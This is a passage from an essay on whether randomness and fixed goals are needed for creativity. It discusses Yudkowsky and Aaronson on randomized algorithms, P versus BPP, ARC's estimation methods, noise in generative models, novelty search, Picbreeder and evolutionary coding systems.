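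Yudkowsky explains that both results describe the worst case. The deterministic algorithm does worst when the environment anticipates each prediction and arranges for experts with slightly more than half the weight to be wrong. The randomized algorithm has a better bound only because the proof assumes that the environment can't predict its random numbers, and the bound would not hold against an adversary that had a copy of them. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real problems, where the environment rarely anticipates the algorithm's predictions. A reader simulated experts with independent errors and found that the deterministic version did better, and that both versions far outperformed their bounds.

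He also warned that a smaller upper bound doesn't prove an algorithm better, since somebody might later find a tighter bound for its rival. That is true in general, but here no bound for a deterministic algorithm could be as low as the randomized algorithm's. Suppose one expert always says yes and another always says no. An adversary who knows a deterministic algorithm can make it wrong in all of 1,000 rounds, while the better expert is wrong in at most 500. The randomized algorithm would make at most about 695 mistakes on average. Randomness therefore helps against an adversary who can foresee everything except the coin flips.

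### What chance can guarantee

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, granted Yudkowsky's central point in the comments, noting that it follows from convexity. A random mixture of strategies scores the average of their separate scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. So if someone knows how probable each input is, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as the mixture.

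Aaronson disagreed about cases where nobody knows the probabilities. For example, the task might be to find which half of a string of a million binary digits contains the 1s, when exactly a quarter of the digits are 1s and all of them are in the same half. In the worst case, any deterministic method checks 250,000 zeros in the half that contains the 1s and must check one more digit to be certain. A method that checks positions at random finds a 1 after about four checks on average.

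Readers complained that Aaronson was comparing a worst case with an average. He answered that he was averaging only over the algorithm's own coin flips, so the figure of four holds for every possible string. A deterministic search that alternates between the halves would also be quick on most strings but very slow on some.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the mathematics. He wanted computer scientists to replace "in the worst case" with a description of an adversarial superintelligence that can read the algorithm's entire state except the bits labelled random. Aaronson agreed that his field assumes such an opponent, but said the reason is ignorance about which inputs will arrive. Yudkowsky replied that once people know their probability distribution, they should work with that. Aaronson thought this condition was very hard to meet, since a programmer usually has only a vague idea of the typical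 input. Quicksort supports his point, because the simple version is very slow on sorted lists, and people often sort lists that are already in order, even with no adversary choosing the input.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, took Aaronson's side in *The Power of Noise* (2014). He too accepted the convexity argument but thought it settled too little. He argued that a person who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors should start choosing at random, even if the opponent is just a better player and not a superintelligence. He also argued that a software component is hard to reuse if it works only when its inputs follow a particular distribution, and nobody can tell from a single input whether they do. In another example, a seller values an item at $800 and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. If the buyer pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting it, each gains $50 on average.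 The lottery makes a trade possible, though it doesn't help anyone find a better item.

Controlled trials are more directly relevant to creativity. To learn whether a training programme raises earnings, researchers assign people to it at random, which protects against biases they can't identify. Any other method might favour people who would have earned more anyway, and the researchers could fully correct for that only if they knew every factor that affects earnings.

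A creative person may need the same protection. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked about people who distrust their own judgement and think they need something to disrupt their habits. In Yudkowsky's terms, their search ordering keeps producing the same kind of idea, much as the foolish program keeps entering 0-0-0-0. He would advise them to use what they know about the habit to search somewhere better. But a designer may know that her ideas are repetitive without knowing which of her assumptions is responsible, and a word picked at random from a dictionary may get her past that assumption. She still needs her own criterion to judge which of the resulting ideas are good.

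Yudkowsky allows that randomness can defeat an intelligent adversary, and that it can be worth using when exploiting all one's knowledge would take more computing than it saves. The second exception applies widely, because every real searcher has limited time. It doesn't contradict his account of where good solutions come from, but it makes "noise has no power" poor practical advice for anyone who doesn't yet have a better method.

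### P, BPP and the price of doing without chance

Computer scientists have a precise version of the question of how much giving up randomness slows computation. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for randomized algorithms with a small chance of error on each input. Every problem in P is in BPP. Most experts believe that the two classes are equal, in which case giving up randomness never causes more than a polynomial slowdown. But in 2008 Aaronson ranked the problem alongside P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable.

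Nobody appears to have proved either answer as of early December 2026. A proof that P and BPP differ would also show that P and NP differ, because a theorem by Clemens Lautemann, discussed in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), places BPP in a class that would equal P if P equalled NP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (24 November 2026) mentions that a randomized algorithm can test in polynomial time whether a certain kind of circuit computes a nonzero polynomial. A proof that P = BPP would also give a deterministic polynomial-time test.

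Researchers have removed chance from some narrower problems. In June, five computer scientists posted a fast parallel algorithm that pairs people with willing partners without using randomness. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, called this a central problem in derandomization that had been open since the 1980s. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI released a proof that randomness doesn't let algorithms solve more problems if their memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. OpenAI later added a version in Lean, the proof-checking language.

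Even a proof that P = BPP would only partly vindicate Yudkowsky. Steinhardt expects such a proof to rely on very good pseudorandom numbers, not on careful reasoning about which inputs are likely. Algorithms would then not need true randomness, but they might still need choices that look random relative to the problem they are solving.

### Analysis in place of sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, is trying to replace chance with the kind of knowledge that Yudkowsky had in mind. It wants to estimate how often a neural network will do something catastrophic. The usual method is to run the network on *N* random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error of this estimate is the variance of the output divided by *N*, but very rare events take too many runs to find this way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of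 a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

ARC conjectures, in its "matching sampling principle", that such knowledge is always available in some form. Every network should have an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets an estimator deduce an answer from the network's structure and do at least as well as sampling in about the same time. ARC cites *Worse Than Random* for a similar idea. It doesn't claim that the estimator can always beat sampling, because some facts have no explanation. If the answer depends on 1,024 unrelated results and there is time to compute only 512, the estimator can do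 little better than compute those and guess the rest.

The first results support Yudkowsky's claim that knowledge can replace chance. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. These networks had random weights, however, and ARC has yet to extend the method to trained networks, whose structure is much more complicated. Estimating an average is also a different task from coming up with an idea, and an explanation may exist but still be too hard to find.

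### Noise in language and image models

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely ones. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the right place for the randomness. They built four small tasks in which a model had to learn a hidden rule from examples and then produce new cases of it. In one, the model learned which "children" belonged to which "parents" and had to name two siblings followed by their parent. They compare this to writing a pun about spies wearing sneakers, where the writer must think of the punchline first even though it comes last. The score was the share of outputs that obeyed the rule, didn't appear in the training data and didn't repeat each other.

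In some runs, Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string in front of every training example and gave the model new strings at test time. The model then produced varied and original answers even when it always chose the most probable next token. Without the strings, their larger model, with two billion parameters, scored close to zero at every temperature they tried. They suggest that a random string at the start lets the model settle on one plan and carry it out, while drawing each token separately forces it to keep many plans open at once. The randomized Kasparov has a similar weakness because it draws each move separately.

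They admit that they don't fully understand the effect. On a smaller model, the advantage over temperature in two of the tasks depended on a common setting that restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. The score also requires variety, so a model that gave the same brilliant answer 100 times would get 0.01. A creative surprise in Yudkowsky's sense requires only one good idea. The model needs a different starting point for each answer, and strings from a deterministic generator could presumably provide one.

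Image generators make it easier to separate the effect of noise from everything else. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training pictures, then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a network that learned this task perfectly from a finite set of pictures would turn any starting noise into one of those pictures, so the random start by itself would produce only copies.

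Kamb and Ganguli trace the originality to two limits on the network. It adjusts each pixel using only a small patch around it, and it treats a patch in much the same way wherever it appears. Different parts of the image therefore come to resemble patches from different training pictures, forming a new mosaic. Such models sometimes draw people with too many limbs because distant parts of the picture no longer constrain one another late in the process. Kamb and Ganguli used these limits to derive formulas that predict the image a trained network will make from given noise. For simple networks on four sets of pictures, the median agreement was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. It fell to about 0.77 for networks with attention, a mechanism that connects distant parts of an image.

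In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several versions of a network on the same 1,000 photographs of celebrities and started them all from the same noise. The standard version, with three layers that shrink the image, made new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four mostly copied the training photographs, and one with two produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the network's capacity without changing the size of its patches made the faces blurry, so small patches can't be the whole explanation. Levine and Weiss conclude that the network's built-in tendencies have to suit the kind of picture it is learning to make.

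In these models, the starting noise determines which picture comes out, but the network and its training data determine whether it will be a copy, a new face or a mess. The cleaning-up process doesn't compare finished pictures and keep the best, so a person who wants a good one has to choose it.

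## Does creative work need a goal?

Anyone who picks the best of a thousand generated pictures must have some standard for "best". Yudkowsky's law is that such a standard exists, which is easy to confuse with the stronger claim that the standard guided the work. A criterion is a standard for judging an outcome good, whether or not anyone used it to find that outcome. An objective is a criterion that guides a search during the search itself. Someone who strolls along a beach with no plan and comes home with driftwood that makes a fine lamp has met a criterion without having an objective. Yudkowsky's slogan, "No optimization without goals", doesn't distinguish criteria from objectives.

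### Changing the aim

Creative people often change their goals halfway. An engineer who set out to build a better vehicle with horses may end up building one with fire. Yudkowsky answers that these are local goals, which serve further ones. In his example, someone uses horses to build a vehicle so that they can drive to the supermarket, buy food and avoid starving. They could creatively replace almost any link in this chain by walking, growing their own vegetables or even finding a way to run their body on electricity. But Yudkowsky doesn't count preferring to starve as creative, because it takes no effort or intelligence, and people who broke rules this way would soon become easy to predict.

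A hunger striker might disagree that staying alive is the final goal. Refusing food can be an inventive form of protest, and it is good by a criterion that the striker ranks above survival. The example is consistent with the law that creative work needs a goal, but the final goal is evidently not the same for everyone.

Sometimes people want to change their deepest preferences. Many people in the seventeenth century accepted the enslavement of people with a different skin colour, and later generations count the rejection of slavery as moral progress. Yudkowsky argues that if this change was important, not just any change would have done. If nothing made one set of values better than another, nobody would have a reason to change the values they already had.

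This shows that every improvement needs a standard, but not that all improvements share the same one, just as everybody has a mother but not the same mother. A society might use its ideas about fairness to correct its ideas about punishment, and a century later correct its ideas about fairness using what it has learned about suffering. The law requires only a standard for each step, although the chain that ends in not starving suggests a more permanent one.

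### Art that breaks every rule

Some artists say they want to break all the rules, even the rule that art must aim at something. Yudkowsky thinks they still obey an unspoken rule, because their real goal is to break the surface rules in a way that lets sophisticated critics praise them with a straight face. A blank canvas is now staid modern art, and a heap of garbage goes further, but critics would reject a realistic landscape because it might delight a novice. Yudkowsky imagines claiming somebody else's garbage as his own work, and then a performance that he never gave. Critics might still discuss these. But if he told nobody about the performance and didn't even apply for a grant, he would get no praise.

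Several readers called this a caricature. One said that conceptual art is a small part of modern art, and listed four exhibitions from a recent visit to the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art that would please an untrained visitor. Yudkowsky asked for a work that showed what he was missing. Another reader suggested Al Held's *The Big N*, a white canvas with a black triangle at the top and another at the bottom. The title lets a viewer see the triangles as the gaps in an enormous letter.

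The museum visitor also defended John Cage's *4′33″*, in which the performers make no sound throughout. The visitor wrote that the piece reads like a stunt on paper, but that hearing it performed gave a new understanding of listening. This is a good counterexample to what Yudkowsky said about critics, because the piece succeeded with a listener for reasons unrelated to praise for rule-breaking. It doesn't contradict his law, though, and the visitor even borrowed his image of an archer hitting a very narrow target to explain why the piece was good.

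Another reader argued that randomness and noise can be astonishingly beautiful, in art or in nature, and mentioned the night sky. Nobody arranged the stars to look beautiful, but a person who finds them beautiful is applying a criterion. Yudkowsky's remark that television static is not beautiful is a judgement of taste, so someone could reject it and still accept the law.

### Games without an end

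One commenter brought up James Carse, a scholar of religion who divided human activities into two kinds in *Finite and Infinite Games* (1986). A finite game has definite rules and ends when somebody wins, while people play an infinite game for the sake of playing. The commenter thought it made no sense to talk about optimizing in an infinite game, and suspected that human life as a whole was one. Another reader answered with the example of children playing house. Nobody wins, but the children can play it better, for instance by settling quarrels so that everyone stays happy.

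A third reader agreed that people don't want to lock the universe into any final state, but replied that people can have preferences about whole histories. A concertgoer values the symphony as a whole, not just its last chord, and a person can prefer one course of life to another without treating any moment in it as the goal.

The reply proves too much, because some preference ordering ranks any given course of events first. If such orderings count, a man who decides everything by coin flips has optimized perfectly, and no artist could be a counterexample. The claim that some criterion exists would then be unfalsifiable, and we would learn nothing from it about creativity in particular.

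Yudkowsky's test is that a hidden goal must shorten the description of what happens, which rules out these orderings made to fit the outcome. A simpler version is to ask what the artist would have rejected. Cage would presumably have objected to a pianist who filled the silence with Chopin. An artist who would have been equally content with any result has no criterion, and only a viewer could supply one. The general law is still close to a definition, but claims about a particular person's goal can be wrong, as the readers showed with modern art.

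### Rewarding difference

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, two computer scientists, challenge the idea that a goal must steer a search. They compare difficult problems to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim pulls. Pulling looks like progress, but the victim escapes by pushing the fingers further in. An objective that rewards apparent progress can therefore lead a search into a dead end.

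Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from the ones with the highest scores. In one version, the score depended on how close to the goal the robot finished. In the other, called novelty search, it depended on how far the robot finished from where other robots had finished:

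novelty = average distance to the *k* nearest finishing points on record

The record held the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been unusually novel. A third version assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
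| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, robots had to move away from the goal before they could reach it, and rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than rewarding nothing. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed only a third as many trials as rewarding closeness did. Two-legged robots trained with novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for those trained on the objective. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison in harder mazes and reported that, in the hardest, novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and objective-based search in none.

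Novelty search still depends on standards that people chose. The program must check whether each robot has reached the goal, or it would keep running after one had. The results also depend on what counts as different. When Lehman and Stanley treated robots as alike if they finished equally far from the goal, even in opposite parts of the maze, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. The walls also helped, because without them a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Lehman and Stanley deny that novelty search is simply "better".

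A defender of Yudkowsky could say that novelty is just another objective, since the program ranks robots by novelty and breeds from the top. The program does work that way, but novelty only guides the search. Nobody wants a robot merely because it stopped somewhere new. A robot solves the hard maze by reaching the goal, even though closeness to the goal is a poor guide to which robot to develop next. Yudkowsky's definition of a creative surprise allows for this difference because it separates the search ordering from the preference ordering.

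In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley draw the much broader conclusion that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a searcher can learn from measuring progress towards it. For example, engineers developed the vacuum tube for radio before it was used in computers. Anyone who had funded only devices that looked like steps towards a computer would probably have ignored it.

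### The skull on Picbreeder

Their best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group launched in 2008. A visitor saw 15 images, chose the most appealing, and got a new set of variations on it. Visitors could publish their favourites for others to develop. A small neural network drew each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its position, and random changes to the network produced the variations. With no common goal, the users bred butterflies, faces and a convincing skull. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces a picture of a car back through pictures of a frog and an eye to one of a face.

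Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these images as targets. They kept the same kind of network and the same evolutionary algorithm, but a program now scored each candidate by its resemblance to the target. Each run had 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations. In 20 runs per image, the search reproduced the simplest pattern 14 times, a crescent 11 times and an eye once. It never reproduced the other three images, including the skull, which Picbreeder's users had reached in 74 generations.

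Woolley and Stanley argue that the program would have done worse with a better measure of resemblance. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, so a program that was good at recognizing skulls would have thrown them out.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that nobody on Picbreeder had to produce that skull. The users produced thousands of images, and Woolley and Stanley chose theirs from these afterwards. Finding any one of many good images is far easier than finding a particular one, whether or not objectives do harm. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this, since they suggest judging Picbreeder by its steady supply of interesting images and not by any single one. The maze experiment is better evidence, because both methods had to reach the same goal, fixed in advance.

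*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, reports that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can reproduce the skull almost exactly when given it as a target. But according to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), parts of the original Picbreeder networks often correspond to recognizable features of the image, while the trained copies tend to be disorganized, and small changes to them have incoherent effects. Training toward an objective can therefore produce the right picture but a network that is a poor starting point for the next one.

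Picbreeder's users had no shared objective, but they did apply criteria: every image survived because somebody liked it better than the others on the screen. The user who bred from the doughnut only had to find it interesting and didn't need to foresee that it would lead to the skull.

### Explanations that nobody can order in advance

The physicist David Deutsch distrusts fixed goals for a different reason. He regards creativity as the ability to produce new explanations, and argues that nobody can specify a new explanation before having it. In a 2012 *Aeon* essay, he compares two programs that a client might order. One converts temperatures, and the client could specify it by listing the correct output for every input. The other must produce an explanation of dark matter that an academic journal would publish. If the client listed the acceptable explanations, none of them would be new,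 because the client would already have thought of them.

Deutsch's position is strongest when applied to the standards themselves. Many nineteenth-century physicists wanted a mechanical model of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary. A machine rewarded for better models of the ether might have kept improving them forever. In "Beyond Reward and Punishment" (2019), Deutsch argues that a creative mind can't be confined to a reward that someone else has fixed, because it must be free to criticize its own aims. By that argument, AlphaGo wasn't creative, because its makers supplied its goal.

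The dark matter example also shows a limit of the first argument. The client can't list the explanations, but the journal's referees can still recognize a good one, so a criterion doesn't have to be a list. In mathematics, a proof checker can accept a proof that no one had imagined when programmers wrote the checker, so a machine can receive a reward for a discovery that nobody could have described beforehand.

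The argument about standards is harder to answer, because referees' ideas of a good explanation also change. Yudkowsky would say that physicists had reasons for giving up the ether, and that those reasons are a criterion. Deutsch can agree, and he has his own criterion, that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. His challenge is to anyone who wants to write the criterion down once and use it as a permanent objective. Yudkowsky's law doesn't guarantee that this is possible.

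### Programs that keep what is good and different

Several recent AI systems combine an objective with a reward for difference. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and tests each new version automatically. *MadEvolve* (2026), which applies the approach to cosmology, calls quality-diversity search a core component of AlphaEvolve. This kind of search keeps the best candidate of each type as well as the best overall. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes how OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, sorts programs into cells by their length and by how much their code differs from other programs. A new program competes with the one already in its cell and replaces it only if it scores higher on the objective.

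The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds. It keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, and is more likely to develop those that score well and have few descendants. Even a weak version has some chance of being chosen, because its descendants may do better. The system did significantly better than a variant without the archive, and *Hyperagents* (2026) found the same for a successor that can also rewrite its method of improving itself.

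These comparisons don't isolate diversity. In the variant without the archive, each new version replaces the last even if it scores worse, so the system loses its best work along with its variety. A fairer baseline would always return to the best version so far. *ParEVO* (2026) tests a system for writing parallel programs with only its diversity archive switched off, but the full system in that comparison also runs on a specially trained model.

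Earle and colleagues came closer to a clean test when they reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of people. In one experiment, they changed only the number of personalities assigned to the models. With 1,000 personalities instead of a single default, the images covered a wider range of subjects, and the score for depicting recognizable objects stayed about the same. Their score for range was slightly higher than the human archive's, 0.734 against 0.730. But between 10% and 20% of the images were noisy psychedelic patterns that depicted nothing. These counted as varied under the measure, so a person still had to look at the images to judge their quality. The researchers thought the human images were better.

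*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against elaborate search methods. It compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with the same $20 budget. One method, which asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The result shows that a good language model can make much of the search machinery unnecessary. It doesn't show that diversity is useless, because neither simple method uses scores to choose which programs to build on, so more than the machinery for diversity was removed. *LEVI* (2026), by contrast, argues that a better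 search design, with an archive of diverse programs, can make up for a smaller model.

Gideoni and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the problem. On one of the nine problems, an inequality for which a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482. This supports Deutsch's view that much of the creative work is deciding what problem to solve, which none of these systems did for itself. But the researchers could tell that the new formulation was better because they still judged it by the old criterion, the size of the bound.
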